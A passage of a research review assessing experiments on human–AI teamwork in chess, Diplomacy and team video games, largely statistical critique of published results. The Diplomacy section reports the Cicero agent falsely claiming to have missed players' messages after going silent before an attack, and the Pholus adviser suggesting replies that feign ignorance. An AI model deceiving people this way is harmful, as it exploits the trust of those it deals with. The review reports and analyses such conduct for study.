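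### Engine advice to real players

Experiments with real chess players have mostly measured how much advice improves a person's play. The ones described here didn't include the engine playing alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

After their simulations, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players, rated between 800 and 2400, through local chess clubs. Each played 30 games, of which 10 began from a position reached by a typical human move, 10 by Stockfish's best move, and 10 by the move that the clone predicted would work best for someone of that rating. The player then finished the game without help against a clone of similar strength, starting with three minutes plus two seconds per move.

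Among players rated below 2000, the clone's choice won significantly more games than either alternative. In the lowest group, the difference was more than 35 percentage points. For players rated 2000 to 2400, the clone's choice did no better than Stockfish's move.

Those differences are far larger than advice would produce in ordinary play, because the researchers used only positions where the clone predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. Detecting the average benefit, between 0.3 and 2.5 points, could have taken tens of thousands of games. The clone's predictions were also too low for the weakest players and much too high for the strongest. Any study that uses a clone in place of a person, including the Maia–Leela simulation, could have similar errors.

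The players also could not reject the advice, since the move was already on the board. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to normal assistance. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an engine revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only warned the player that the moment was critical. In the rest, the player had no help.

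Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Revealing the move improved that decision the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After a warning, they played the next moves better too. For expert players, warnings provided over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, while weaker players gained less from warnings. An expert who knows that a position is critical can often find the move, so much of the engine's contribution is to show when to think. Choosing the moment was also the part of the manager's job that became so difficult with unequal partners.

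Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to a loss of effort and concentration after players are given the answer. Another possible cause is that the engine's move led to a position the player couldn't handle. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often beyond most players, especially non-experts. Loss of effort can't easily explain the results of Narayanan and colleagues, because all their players started from a position without having to accept any advice. Both causes may have contributed to mistakes in the full games. Showing players a move suited to their level, instead of the engine's best move, would help separate the two.

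People also have to decide whether to trust advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after seeing the answers of a stronger or weaker adviser. Good advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, partly because the weaker players lost more by sticking to their first answers. A weak player who manages a team may therefore keep too many of their own moves, even though they have the most to gain from deferring.

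In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 members of a chess club played hand-and-brain chess with a Maia rated 1500 and chose during the game whether to name the type of piece or to make the move with it. The players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so Maia was much stronger than some and much weaker than others, and nobody told them how strong it was. The researchers studied when and why players switched roles, not whether switching won more games. Having the same pairs also play with roles assigned at random would show whether people's choices make the team stronger.

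## Agents as advisers: experiments in Diplomacy

A chess adviser can only help with choosing moves, and the best engines already do that better than any person. Diplomacy players also have to win allies, and the leading agent of 2022 was worse at this than at planning moves. A person and that agent might therefore each contribute something to a team.

### Moves that depend on other people

The board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Players negotiate privately in pairs before giving an order to every army and fleet they control. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. The seven players start roughly equal, so it is hard to gain much without support from other players.

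Promises in Diplomacy are not binding. Meta AI explains in its guide to the game that players can misrepresent their plans. For example, Germany can agree to move into Sweden with England's help, then attack England in Norway instead. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that building long-term trust can therefore be critical to success.

A player's best orders depend on what the other six players will do, and messages can change what they do. An adviser may recommend an attack that works only with an ally's support, but the player still has to get that support.

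### Cicero's tactics and its messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent that uses the board and its conversations with other players to predict what each player will do, then chooses its own orders to do well against those predictions. It also picks the orders it will try to get its conversation partner to play. A language model trained on messages from human games turns both sets of orders into a message. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's prospects. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

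Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where its 82 opponents did not know they were facing an agent. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

The league results don't show how much the messages contributed. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only how dialogue related to the current turn's actions and did not model its effect on later relationships. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player involved in Cicero's development, describes one consequence in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to attack someone, an honest message would have revealed the attack, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero stopped writing to that player. On the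 next turn, it often claimed to have missed the player's message. Players frequently accepted this excuse, at least the first time.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined Cicero's tactics and communication separately. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats, and Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if the winners had been drawn at random, it would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. With each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

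To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation. An attempt counted as successful if a player suggested an order that the recipient had not planned and the recipient then played it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. The program that extracted the suggestions from the messages made some errors, but the gap is large.

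Part of that gap may come from distrust. These players knew that some of their opponents were agents, and they became fairly good at identifying them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet the researchers detected broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, against 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The broken-commitment rates are rough, because about half of the detected cases were false alarms. People send an adviser's suggestions under their own names, so the same words might persuade more people than they did coming from Cicero.

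Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were Cicero's normal ones, a version limited to game actions, or random messages from old games. The best setting added only 0.2 centres over random messages, which was not significant, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero's success against its copies therefore depended very little on what it wrote. Messages may matter more in games with people, because copies of Cicero adopted only 7.0% of each other's suggestions.

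These results are the main reason to expect synergy in Diplomacy. Cicero could plan the orders while the person negotiated, so each would do what they do better. However, the person would have to win support for Cicero's plan without necessarily knowing the reasons for it.

### How Pholus gave advice

Pholus, the adviser built by Gu and colleagues, shows players what Cicero would do in their position and updates its advice whenever they send a message. The researchers recruited experienced players from Diplomacy websites and tournaments, and novices from university board-game clubs who had never played and did not know the rules. Each game had two to five people and lasted up to three hours, with ten minutes per turn. Each player received a $70 gift card and up to $29 more for good results.

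At the start of a turn, players entered their intended orders and then began to negotiate. Each turn, the software randomly assigned each player to one of four settings: no advice, suggested messages, suggested orders, or both. Each suggested message came with a recommended recipient.

In one example, a player used the advice without copying it. Playing Austria, they considered an opening that relied on Italy and Russia to cooperate while Austria captured Serbia and Greece. Pholus suggested a more defensive opening. The player eventually allied with Italy against Turkey and used the unit in Vienna to guard against a Russian attack.

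The experiment comprised 12 games, 41 players and 1,070 player turns, or about 26 turns per person. Only 18 ten-minute turns fit into three hours, so the total may include Cicero's own turns, or the short phases in which players retreat and build units. Either way, humans made fewer than 1,070 decisions with negotiation.

### The effect on supply centres

In simplified form, the regression that Gu and colleagues used for the centres gained or lost on each turn is

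gain = constant + power + turn number + player type + advice setting

The model adds or subtracts each term on the right. Under the official rules, centres change owners only every second turn, but the researchers counted a centre as gained as soon as a unit moved in, since units usually stay.

The coefficient was about −0.05 for no advice and was also negative for suggested messages alone. It was slightly positive for suggested orders and highest for suggested orders and messages together.

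A coefficient of −0.05 means one centre fewer every 20 turns, or about 0.7 of a centre over 14 turns. That is small compared with the 18 centres needed to win, though it could matter to a player who has only three or four. Every setting has its own coefficient, and the highest is above zero, so −0.05 isn't the full difference between having advice and having none. The regression also penalised large coefficients, which pulls the estimates towards zero and may understate the effects.

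Chance could easily produce differences of this size. If the gain per turn has a standard deviation of one centre (only a guess) and each setting has 270 turns (about a quarter of the total), the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 0.09 centres. Turns in the same game also affect one another, which would make the error larger. The ranking of the four settings is therefore uncertain, including the surprising result for messages.

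Suggested messages could harm players when they don't match the players' plans. Cicero writes its messages to fit a particular set of orders. Pholus tried to infer the player's plan from the orders they had entered, but players reported that its messages often did not fit their alliances and intentions. Someone who sends such a message may get help with an attack they never make, or annoy an ally they need. Players who also see the recommended orders can choose orders and messages that match, which would explain why the combination did best. Reading suggestions also takes up part of the ten minutes players have to negotiate.

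Carry-over between turns makes the value of messages particularly hard to measure. An order can capture a centre immediately, but a message that builds trust may bring gains three turns later, so the coefficient for messages may understate how useful they were.

### Did novices reach the veterans' level?

Gu and colleagues conclude that novices with advice performed about as well as veterans, because the estimated benefit of advice in their model roughly equals the disadvantage of being a novice. But veterans also had advice on most turns, and the model as described uses the same effect for each kind of advice for all players, so a veteran with the same advice would still be ahead of the novice. To find out whether advice helps novices more, the researchers would have to estimate its effect separately for the two groups.

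They also report five games in which novices received both kinds of advice. Only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Three or four of the seven players are normally eliminated. If there was one novice per game and each had an even chance of survival, at most one of the five would be eliminated about 19% of the time. The result is more impressive if unaided novices usually do worse than average, as Gu and colleagues say, but no novices played whole games without advice for comparison.

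### How much of the advice did players take?

| | Suggested orders accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates probably understate how much advice people used, because Pholus kept revising its suggestions during the turn and a player can submit only one final set of orders. For another measure, described below, the researchers counted 333 recommended orders for novices. If the other 539 in the table were earlier versions, novices who accepted every current order and no outdated ones would have an acceptance rate of 38%. The novices' actual rate of 32.6% would then be very high, but the veterans' 6.4% would still be low.

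Veterans may also have had less need to accept Pholus's advice. Some said that its recommended orders often matched their own, and a player who has already entered the same order can agree with the advice without accepting it.

Gu and colleagues therefore measured how closely the orders matched, whether or not the player had accepted them. If x is the player's set of orders and y is the recommended set, then

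agreement = (number of orders in both x and y) / (number of orders in x)

Equivalence is 1 if the player's orders are identical to the recommended orders and 0 otherwise. A player with five units who gives four of the recommended orders has an agreement of 80% and an equivalence of 0.

At the start of a turn, novices' average agreement was 80% and their average equivalence was 46%. By the end, agreement had fallen by about 10 points and equivalence by about 8. Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that novices did not follow the advice blindly. Negotiation may have given them reasons to change their plans, which is what a person is supposed to contribute. But Pholus was also revising its advice, which could explain some of the drop.

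The 80% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Novices may have copied the advice or found most of the same orders themselves, or Pholus may have adapted to the orders they had entered. Novices received 333 recommended orders in 134 sets, about 2.5 per set, and with so few units some matches are likely by chance. Computing the recommendations on turns when players couldn't see them would show how much players agree with Pholus without its help.

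Experienced players may also reject advice they believe is good. Zijlstra says he learned from Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of Diplomacy without messages, to retreat towards easily defended regions when under attack. But he won't play its full opening as Germany, which depends on France not attacking. He suspects the opening would improve his average result, but hates the idea of losing a game he would otherwise do well in. An adviser that maximises expected results will sometimes recommend risks its user doesn't want to take.

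### Can advice help when nobody follows it?

Gu and colleagues suggest that simply reading advice can help. This is plausible because a suggested order can alert the player to a threat or an opportunity, and a suggested message can prompt them to contact someone they had forgotten. In the chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, warning expert players that a position was critical gave them most of the benefit of seeing the best move.

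The Diplomacy data don't establish this. Researchers can use random assignment to estimate the effect of showing advice, but that effect includes the turns on which players followed it. Comparing only the turns on which players rejected it wouldn't fix this, because people are more likely to reject advice when they have a better idea. A cleaner test would give some players a general warning or the reasons behind a plan, without orders to copy.

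Players also reworded suggested messages, which the acceptance rate doesn't count. For example, Pholus proposed "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote the same question as a full sentence. To detect this, Gu and colleagues converted messages into diagrams of their meaning and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. This pair scored 0.74, and many others also scored highly, so they conclude that many of the players' messages were small variations on the advice.

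The score is a rough guide, though. One pair of messages scored 0.56, and both refused a request because the unit was needed in Burgundy. Another pair scored 0.55 even though Pholus suggested warning Turkey of a Russian attack and the player wrote about holding Marseilles. Players discussing the same map will also use many of the same words without any advice. Scoring hidden suggestions against the messages of players who never saw them would provide a baseline.

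In at least one case, the person's own message worked well. The person playing Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested replies that feigned ignorance. The player ignored them, asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and kept the city. A team that combined Cicero's orders with this kind of judgement could be stronger than either member, but we can't tell from one episode how often that happens.

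### Augmentation, but no test of synergy

The regression and the novices' results offer some evidence of augmentation. Synergy would require advised players to do better than Cicero in the same seats, and nothing suggests that they did. Cicero, playing for itself, won eight of the twelve games.

Those eight wins are weak evidence that Cicero was stronger than the people it played. If each of the 41 people played once, Cicero held 43 of the 84 seats. Picking the winners at random would then have given it about six wins on average, and eight or more about 22% of the time. Its 20 wins in 24 games in the earlier study are better evidence. People won at most 4 games from 41 seats with Pholus available, compared with at most 4 from 69 seats in the earlier study, but these are too few wins to learn much about whether the advice helped.

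No one played a whole game as a full human–agent team, since people saw the agent's suggestions for both orders and messages on only about a quarter of their turns.

A direct test could put a human–agent team at a table with six copies of Cicero and rotate the powers. The baseline is known in advance, because seven copies of Cicero would each win one game in seven on average, or 14.3%, if there were no draws. If the team's true win rate were 20%, it would take about 320 games to show that it beats this baseline. Comparing final centre counts, where the baseline is 34/7 or about 4.9, would probably take fewer.

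But playing against six copies of Cicero would give the person little chance to use their main strength, persuasion. In the 2024 study, people persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts but Cicero in only 8.6%. A team that shows no synergy against six copies of Cicero might still show it against six people. To test fairly whether combining Cicero's tactics with human diplomacy helps, the team and Cicero alone should each play against the same mix of human opponents.

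### Warning players about lies

Later work by some of the same researchers gives the agent a narrower job. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a tool called CTRL-D that flags proposals likely to be deceptive. It extracts the orders that the sender asks for and promises from a message, then uses Cicero's estimates of each player's prospects to calculate three numbers:

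- **Bait:** how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender keeps the promise.
- **Switch:** how much the recipient would lose if they accept and the sender breaks the promise.
- **Edge:** how much the sender would gain from the recipient's acceptance while planning to betray them.

In an invented example, Austria asks Italy for help. Italy's prospects are worth 6 if both cooperate, 5 if Italy keeps to its own plan while Austria does as promised, and 3 if Italy helps and Austria attacks, so bait is 1 and switch is 3. Attacking is worth 7 to Austria if Italy helps and 5 if it doesn't, so edge is 2. Italy would gain from cooperation but lose more from betrayal, and Austria has a reason to lie.

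A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. The test used 1,000 messages from games between people, and the senders had marked 80 of them as lies. CTRL-D caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. A language model with 8 billion parameters was also given Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, so a player would soon learn to ignore it. The model is small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show how well today's best models would do.

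People need help detecting lies. In the 2024 games, players suspected 162 messages from other people of being lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that senders had marked as deliberate lies. They therefore caught 11% of the lies, and only 3% of their suspicions were correct. CTRL-D caught 24%, and 95% of its warnings were correct. The two sets of games differ, but the gap in false alarms is so large that the tool could probably help.

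CTRL-D mostly misses lies that don't involve specific orders, such as false declarations of loyalty. Two thirds of the lies it missed contained no proposal that it could extract. It did less well on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero, where reviewers judged 73% of its warnings correct. False alarms can occur because Cicero's estimates can identify a promise that a player would gain by breaking, but people sometimes keep such promises. This happened in the first test's one false alarm, when the player controlling Germany could have gained by betraying Russia and didn't.

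The tests measured only detection, and the researchers say they still need to try the warnings in live games. A warning could save a player from a betrayal but could also lead them to refuse an honest alliance. The University of Maryland describes the wider project as aiming to prevent over-trust by prompting people to think again, and its project page lists no later trial with Diplomacy players. Over-trust was not the obvious problem with Pholus, since veterans accepted so little of its advice.

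Players couldn't give Pholus a general aim, such as staying allied with Germany, but newer language models could fix this. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of another conquest game with negotiation, researchers changed how language-model agents played by adding a sentence to their instructions, such as one telling them to choose an ally at the start and keep negotiating with it. A player could give an adviser similar instructions. The standard agents in that study also kept 70.2% of their agreements, against 65.4% for people, so they were at least about as reliable as human partners. But these agents played for themselves rather than advising people. Zhu and colleagues gave people language-model advisers, though in their bargaining game, which has no armies to coordinate.

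## Agents as teammates in team games

A Diplomacy player could ignore a suggestion from Pholus, but in a team game the agent acts on its own and its human teammates have to adapt to what it does. A mixed team shows synergy only if it does better than both an all-human team and an all-agent team of the same size.

### Capture the Flag and Dota 2

Two projects that became widely known in 2019 put agents into team video games. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents trained to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena (unrelated to the security contests of the same name). Two teams of two each guard a flag, and the team that steals the other's flag more often in five minutes wins. Players can also "tag" opponents to send them back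 to their own base.

The researchers trained 30 agents together and drew each agent's teammate and opponents from the rest of the group, usually at a similar skill level. Varying the partners mattered because when agents trained in fixed pairs, one sometimes stood in a corner while its partner did the work, according to *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019).

Forty people then joined a tournament, and each played seven games with teammates and opponents assigned at random. Nobody told them which players were agents, and they couldn't talk to one another. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents, but this result doesn't show how well mixed teams played.

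Jaderberg and colleagues describe one result for mixed pairs. The only people who beat a pair of agents had an agent as their teammate, and these mixed pairs won 5% of the time. Another pair of the same agents would score 50% by symmetry. Against this opponent, the mixed pair therefore had an augmentation of about 5 percentage points and a synergy of 5 − 50 = −45. The 40 people filled only 280 seats across all line-ups, so the 5% probably comes from few games, and a single win in 20 would produce it.

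The result is about what one would expect if a pair's strength were the sum of its members' strengths. A score of 5% puts the mixed pair about 510 Elo points behind the agents. If each person lowers a team's rating by 510 points, two people would be 1,020 points behind and win about 0.3% of their games, which is consistent with nobody having seen two people win. Jaderberg and colleagues also calculated their Elo ratings by adding up the ratings of a team's members. Such ratings can't reveal synergy, because the formula gives each player the same rating with every partner.

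According to Lu, mixed pairs did better than pairs of people, and people preferred agents as teammates. In a later account of the *Capture the Flag* project, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other people. Part of the agents' advantage was physical, since 80% of their tags hit the target, compared with 48% of people's, and they reacted about twice as fast. But strong human players won only 21% of the time against agents trained with a built-in 267-millisecond delay.

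Dota 2 is a five-a-side game much like Honor of Kings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against teams from the public. The 99.4% includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, which were counted as wins for the agents. Without those games, the figure is 99.0%. OpenAI also put people and agents on the same team, but only in exhibition games, and both results above come from teams of five agents.

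OpenAI Five had a win rate of 99.4%, so a human partner could have added at most 0.6 percentage points. Only a stronger opponent, such as another team of the same agents, could have revealed synergy. A person would also have been an unfamiliar teammate, because copies of a single network controlled all five heroes (the characters that players control) and each agent had trained only alongside copies of itself.

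### Commands in Honor of Kings

In Gao and colleagues' study of Honor of Kings, human players and their agent teammates faced a team of agents and could coordinate by exchanging commands. Each command specifies one of 144 squares on the map, one of 103 units to deal with there, such as a monster or a turret, and a time limit. The limit is always 20 seconds because expert players complete about 80% of such manoeuvres in that time.

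An agent that accepts a person's command goes to the place indicated but decides for itself what to do there. For example, if a player signals an attack on the dragon, the agent will head for the dragon's square but may then choose a better target.

Gao and colleagues trained the agents in three stages. They first trained a network to produce commands, using recorded games by players in the top 1%. For each moment in a recording, the network predicted where the player would be 20 seconds later and which unit they would be dealing with. The agents therefore learned to issue the kind of commands implied by expert players' own movements.

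Next came the network that controls the hero. The researchers started from WuKong, an existing agent that easily beats strong human players, and trained it further by self-play. Besides the usual rewards for gold, kills, damage and winning, it earned a bonus at every step for approaching the commanded place:

bonus = distance to the place before the step − distance after it

The weight on this bonus determines how obedient the agent is. With a very high weight, agents completed nearly every command but won far fewer games, partly because they walked into places where they died. Gao and colleagues chose a weight at which agents completed 82% of commands, about as many as people did, and still won about half their games against the best earlier agents.

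Finally, they trained a selector that estimates the value of every command an agent has received, including its own, and picks the best. It learned from the rewards that agents went on to collect in self-play games, where they sent one another commands. For each 20-second period, the reward was

reward = rewards before arrival + 2 × rewards after arrival

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 point on the way to the dragon and 3 points there, or 4 points on the way to clear a lane and 1 point there. The lane earns more in total, 5 points to 4. But the selector's reward counts points earned at the destination twice, giving 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for the dragon and 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 for the lane, so the selector favours the dragon. The doubling stops agents from accepting commands just because they would earn points on the way.

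The last two stages took three days and more than 60,000 processors. No person played alongside the agents at any stage, so human behaviour influenced them only through the recorded games.

Before bringing in people, Gao and colleagues tested teams of five agents over 600 matches per pairing. "Standard" agents, which carry out their own commands and ignore everyone else's, won 49.2% of their matches against WuKong, as expected of agents with the same abilities. Agents that followed one another's commands indiscriminately did much worse. They won 18.5% when they followed a randomly chosen command and 39.5% when they followed the nearest one. Agents with the trained selector, called "communicating" agents below, won 57.8%.

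### Win rates with people on the team

The game's publisher recruited 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. They played with standard, random and communicating agents, always against five standard agents. Each earned $5 a game and $2 more for a win. The top-1% players also played in teams with two or three people.

| Agents on the team | One top-30% player, four agents | One top-1% player, four agents | Two top-1% players, three agents | Three top-1% players, two agents |
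|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Communicating | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Five standard agents playing five standard agents score 50% by symmetry. Replacing one agent with a top-1% player therefore lowers the team's score by 8 percentage points, and a top-30% player lowers it by 27, so none of these teams shows synergy.

This assumes that both sides react equally fast. Gao and colleagues slowed the agents in the human test to match strong players, but they don't say whether they also slowed the opposing team. If they slowed only the teammates, a team of five slowed agents would score below 50%, and the people lowered their teams' scores by less than these figures suggest.

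Communicating agents raised the win rate by 10 to 14 points in every column. With one top-1% player, their win rate was 54%, the only result in the table above 50%. Showing synergy would require comparing that result with five communicating agents under the rules of the human test, and Gao and colleagues didn't include such a team.

The missing win rate for an all-agent team can be estimated in two ways. In the agent-only tests, a communicating team won about 60% of its games, compared with the 50% a standard team would win against the same opponent. By that estimate, the mixed team's 54% is 6 points short. But those agents could send commands to one another, which the researchers prohibited when people were playing. Under that ban, each member of an all-agent team would have only its own command to carry out, just like a standard agent, so the team should win about 50%. The mixed team would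 then be 4 points ahead.

The ban makes sense for measuring what agents gain by exchanging commands with a person. But someone who wanted to win would also let the agents communicate with each other, and the higher baseline would apply. One agent-only test came close to the conditions of the human test. Every 20 seconds, one randomly chosen agent sent a command and the other four could only receive. Communicating agents did about as well this way as when everyone could send, so a team with one agent sending at a time won roughly 60%, compared with 54% for a team with a top-1% player. The match isn't exact, because the sender kept changing and the human's teammates could also send commands to the human. Still, this is the closest result to the missing baseline, and it suggests that the person made the team slightly worse.

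There are too few matches to tell whether the true figure differs from 50%, though the exact number is unclear. Each participant played 20 matches alongside four agents, which could mean 20 with each type of agent or 20 in all. The cells for single players would contain about 300 matches under the first reading and about 100 under the second. Even with 300, the 95% interval for the 54% would run from 48% to 60%. Telling a true 54% from 50% would take roughly 1,225 matches.

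The schedule for larger teams is more puzzling. If each top-1% player played ten matches in a team of three people, each cell would contain either 50 or about 17 matches. Neither number can produce the 3% in the table, because one win in 17 is about 6%, one win in 50 is 2%, and two wins in 50 are 4%. The real schedule must have been different, and the win rates for these teams may come from few matches.

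### More people, and better ones

Gao and colleagues didn't test a team of five people. WuKong easily beats strong players, and three top-1% players with two standard agents won only 8% of their games, so five people would presumably win very few. Augmentation is therefore probably large in every column. Most of it comes from replacing people with stronger agents, though, which would help even if the people and the agents never cooperated.

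Each additional person seems to have weakened the team more than the one before. One top-1% player among standard agents put the team about 56 Elo points below its opponent. If a second and a third person had each lowered the team's rating by another 56 points, teams with two and three people would have won 34% and 28% of their games, but they won 26% and 8%. One possible reason is that the opposing agents can gang up on the weaker players, and a team with three people has only two agents to help them. The small samples could also explain much of the difference.

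A player's own skill mattered about as much as communication. A top-1% player with standard agents won 42% of the time, slightly more often than a top-30% player with communicating agents (37%).

The gain from communication also has two possible sources. The agents may have benefited from the person's judgement, or the person may have played better by following the agents' commands. Gao and colleagues found that communicating agents responded to 73% of the commands from top-1% players, while those players responded to 79% of the agents' commands and 75% of one another's.

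People may have had good reason to follow the agents' commands. Every 20 seconds, the system estimated the value of each agent's current command from one person's position in the game and sent only the best one. Top-1% players responded to just 36% of the commands from random agents. Tests in which only the person, or only the agents, could send commands would show which direction mattered. If most of the gain came from people following the agents, the shared signals mainly made the person play more like an agent.

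### Partners of equal skill

When the agents are much the better players, poor skill and poor teamwork are hard to tell apart. Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, tried to separate the two by matching the agent's skill to the person's. In their game, which resembles Pong, two players each slide a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce back falling balls, and the number of balls varies by round. The researchers designed the agents to miss about as many balls as people did, from 5% at the easiest level to 65% at the hardest. They tested 63 pairs of people and 288 human–agent pairs.

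The partners faced no opposing team. In some rounds they shared a score, and in others each tried to outscore the other, which is what "competitive" means in the title. A third kind of round measured how good each player was alone, by giving each their own balls and not letting them touch the other's.

Pairs of people had a miss rate about 5 percentage points lower than mixed pairs. They also did clearly better when collaborating than when competing, again by about 5 points. Mixed pairs' miss rate was only 0.6 points lower when they were instructed to collaborate, a difference that could be due to chance.

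Different people took part in the two kinds of pair, so those with agents might just have been worse players. To allow for this, Bennett and colleagues compared each pair with what its own members had done alone:

C = (A's miss rate alone × B's miss rate alone) − the pair's miss rate

The product is the share of balls that would get past both players if each chased every ball independently. For example, if A misses 30% alone and B misses 40%, the pair should miss 12%. If the pair misses 20%, C is −0.08, and working together makes it miss 8 more balls in every 100.

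C was below zero for both kinds of pair, whether they collaborated or competed, so even two people got in each other's way. But C was 0.055 higher for pairs of people than for mixed pairs. Relative to what its members could do alone, a mixed pair let through 5 or 6 more balls in every 100 than a pair of people did. This is better evidence of a teamwork problem than anything in the Honor of Kings results. Bennett and colleagues tested no pairs of agents, but their results still rule out synergy in this game, because a mixed pair that does worse than two people can't be better than both two people and two agents.

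The paddle movements suggest a cause. When two people collaborated, they spread out and divided the screen between them, whereas partners in mixed pairs stayed closer together. The more closely two players' movements matched, the more balls they missed. However, pairs with one type of agent did no better, even though that agent avoided the person's position during collaboration. Perhaps both players have to recognise the division for it to work.

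People may also try less hard with a machine, especially when they are paid a flat fee, as they were here. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an algorithm and told others only that they would play with "another player". This made no difference to performance, which counts against the idea, although the second group may have guessed that their partner was an algorithm.

### An expert among four agents

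A person who is better than the agents should help a team more. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, October 2026) includes a small trial of this kind. In the game, two teams of five characters with different abilities fight each other. The Mage, for example, does the most damage but dies easily, and the Priest can heal but can't attack. Each turn, both teams choose their moves at the same time. A kill is worth one point, or two if the victim is near its own starting area, and the first team to 20 points wins.

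Nine systems, six trained and three hand-written, competed in the game's opening tournament. The game's lead developer, who designed it and has played similar games for over 20 years, played three games against the tournament winner. Controlling all five characters, the developer won 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. The margins are stronger evidence than the three wins alone, since an equally skilled player would win all three games one time in eight. In 960 games on the same maps, no other system had beaten the winner by more than 14 points, and the developer did so twice.

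The developer timed abilities better than the agents did. Each character has one powerful ability that takes 30 turns to recharge, and attacks work best when several characters use theirs together. The developer used 89% of these abilities within four turns of a teammate's, where chance alone would give about 60%. The agents did so with 57%. They run separate copies of the same network, so a combined attack requires several independent decisions to coincide. The agents' Mage also wasted its damage boost all 16 times, using it with no enemy in reach.

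The developer then took over the Mage and played with four of the winning agents against the agents that had finished second. The mixed team won two games out of three, by margins within the range that five of the winning agents had achieved against the same opponent on the same maps. Having a human play the character that the agents had used worst therefore produced no visible improvement, though three games are too few to rule one out.

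These games can't fully test synergy because the opponents differed, and the developer never controlled all five characters against the runner-up. The developer beat the tournament winner so heavily that they would probably have beaten the runner-up heavily too, so the better member of this team was almost certainly the human alone. However, one person controlling five characters differs from a team of five people. The developer had no teammates to coordinate with and no time limit, so they could plan every combined attack in full. Five experts with a character each would have had to agree on the timing.

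Hawili and colleagues judge that the partnership failed despite the two wins. On scales from 1 to 7, the developer gave the agents 1 for fluency, trust and predictability, and rated their own share of the work at 7. The developer reported adapting to the agents but saw no sign that the agents adapted in return. The developer's workload was 57.5 out of 100 with one character and four agents, compared with 22.5 when controlling all five characters. These ratings come from one person, who built the game, and the participants in Capture the Flag liked their agent teammates. But an expert who can see what the agents are doing wrong but has no way to tell them may well find the partnership harder than a less skilled player would.

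A command like those in Honor of Kings could have helped here by letting the developer call for a combined attack at a particular place and time, provided the agents had learned when to obey.

### Unfamiliar partners

Some of the drop in performance when a person joins a team may have little to do with the newcomer being human. Hawili and colleagues replaced one character at a time in the winning team with an agent from another trained system. Each of the 25 resulting teams played 1,800 games. The newcomer made 24 of the teams worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, and four of the teams lost more games than they won.

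A newcomer's own strength didn't fully explain how much it hurt the team. The runner-up's agents were the second-best in the tournament when they played together, yet they tied for the most harmful newcomers. Newcomers that stood farther from their teammates hurt the team more, which makes sense in a game where healing and protection work only at short range. This is only a correlation, and standing apart may partly result from the team already playing badly. The other four agents hardly changed their positions to accommodate the newcomer.

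A person joining a team of agents is also a newcomer, and usually differs from them much more than another agent would. The 8-point drop when a top-1% player replaced an agent on a standard team in Honor of Kings could therefore reflect weaker play, unfamiliarity or both. Replacing the same agent with an equally strong one from a different training run would help separate these explanations. If the team again lost 8 points, the person's skill would not be the problem.

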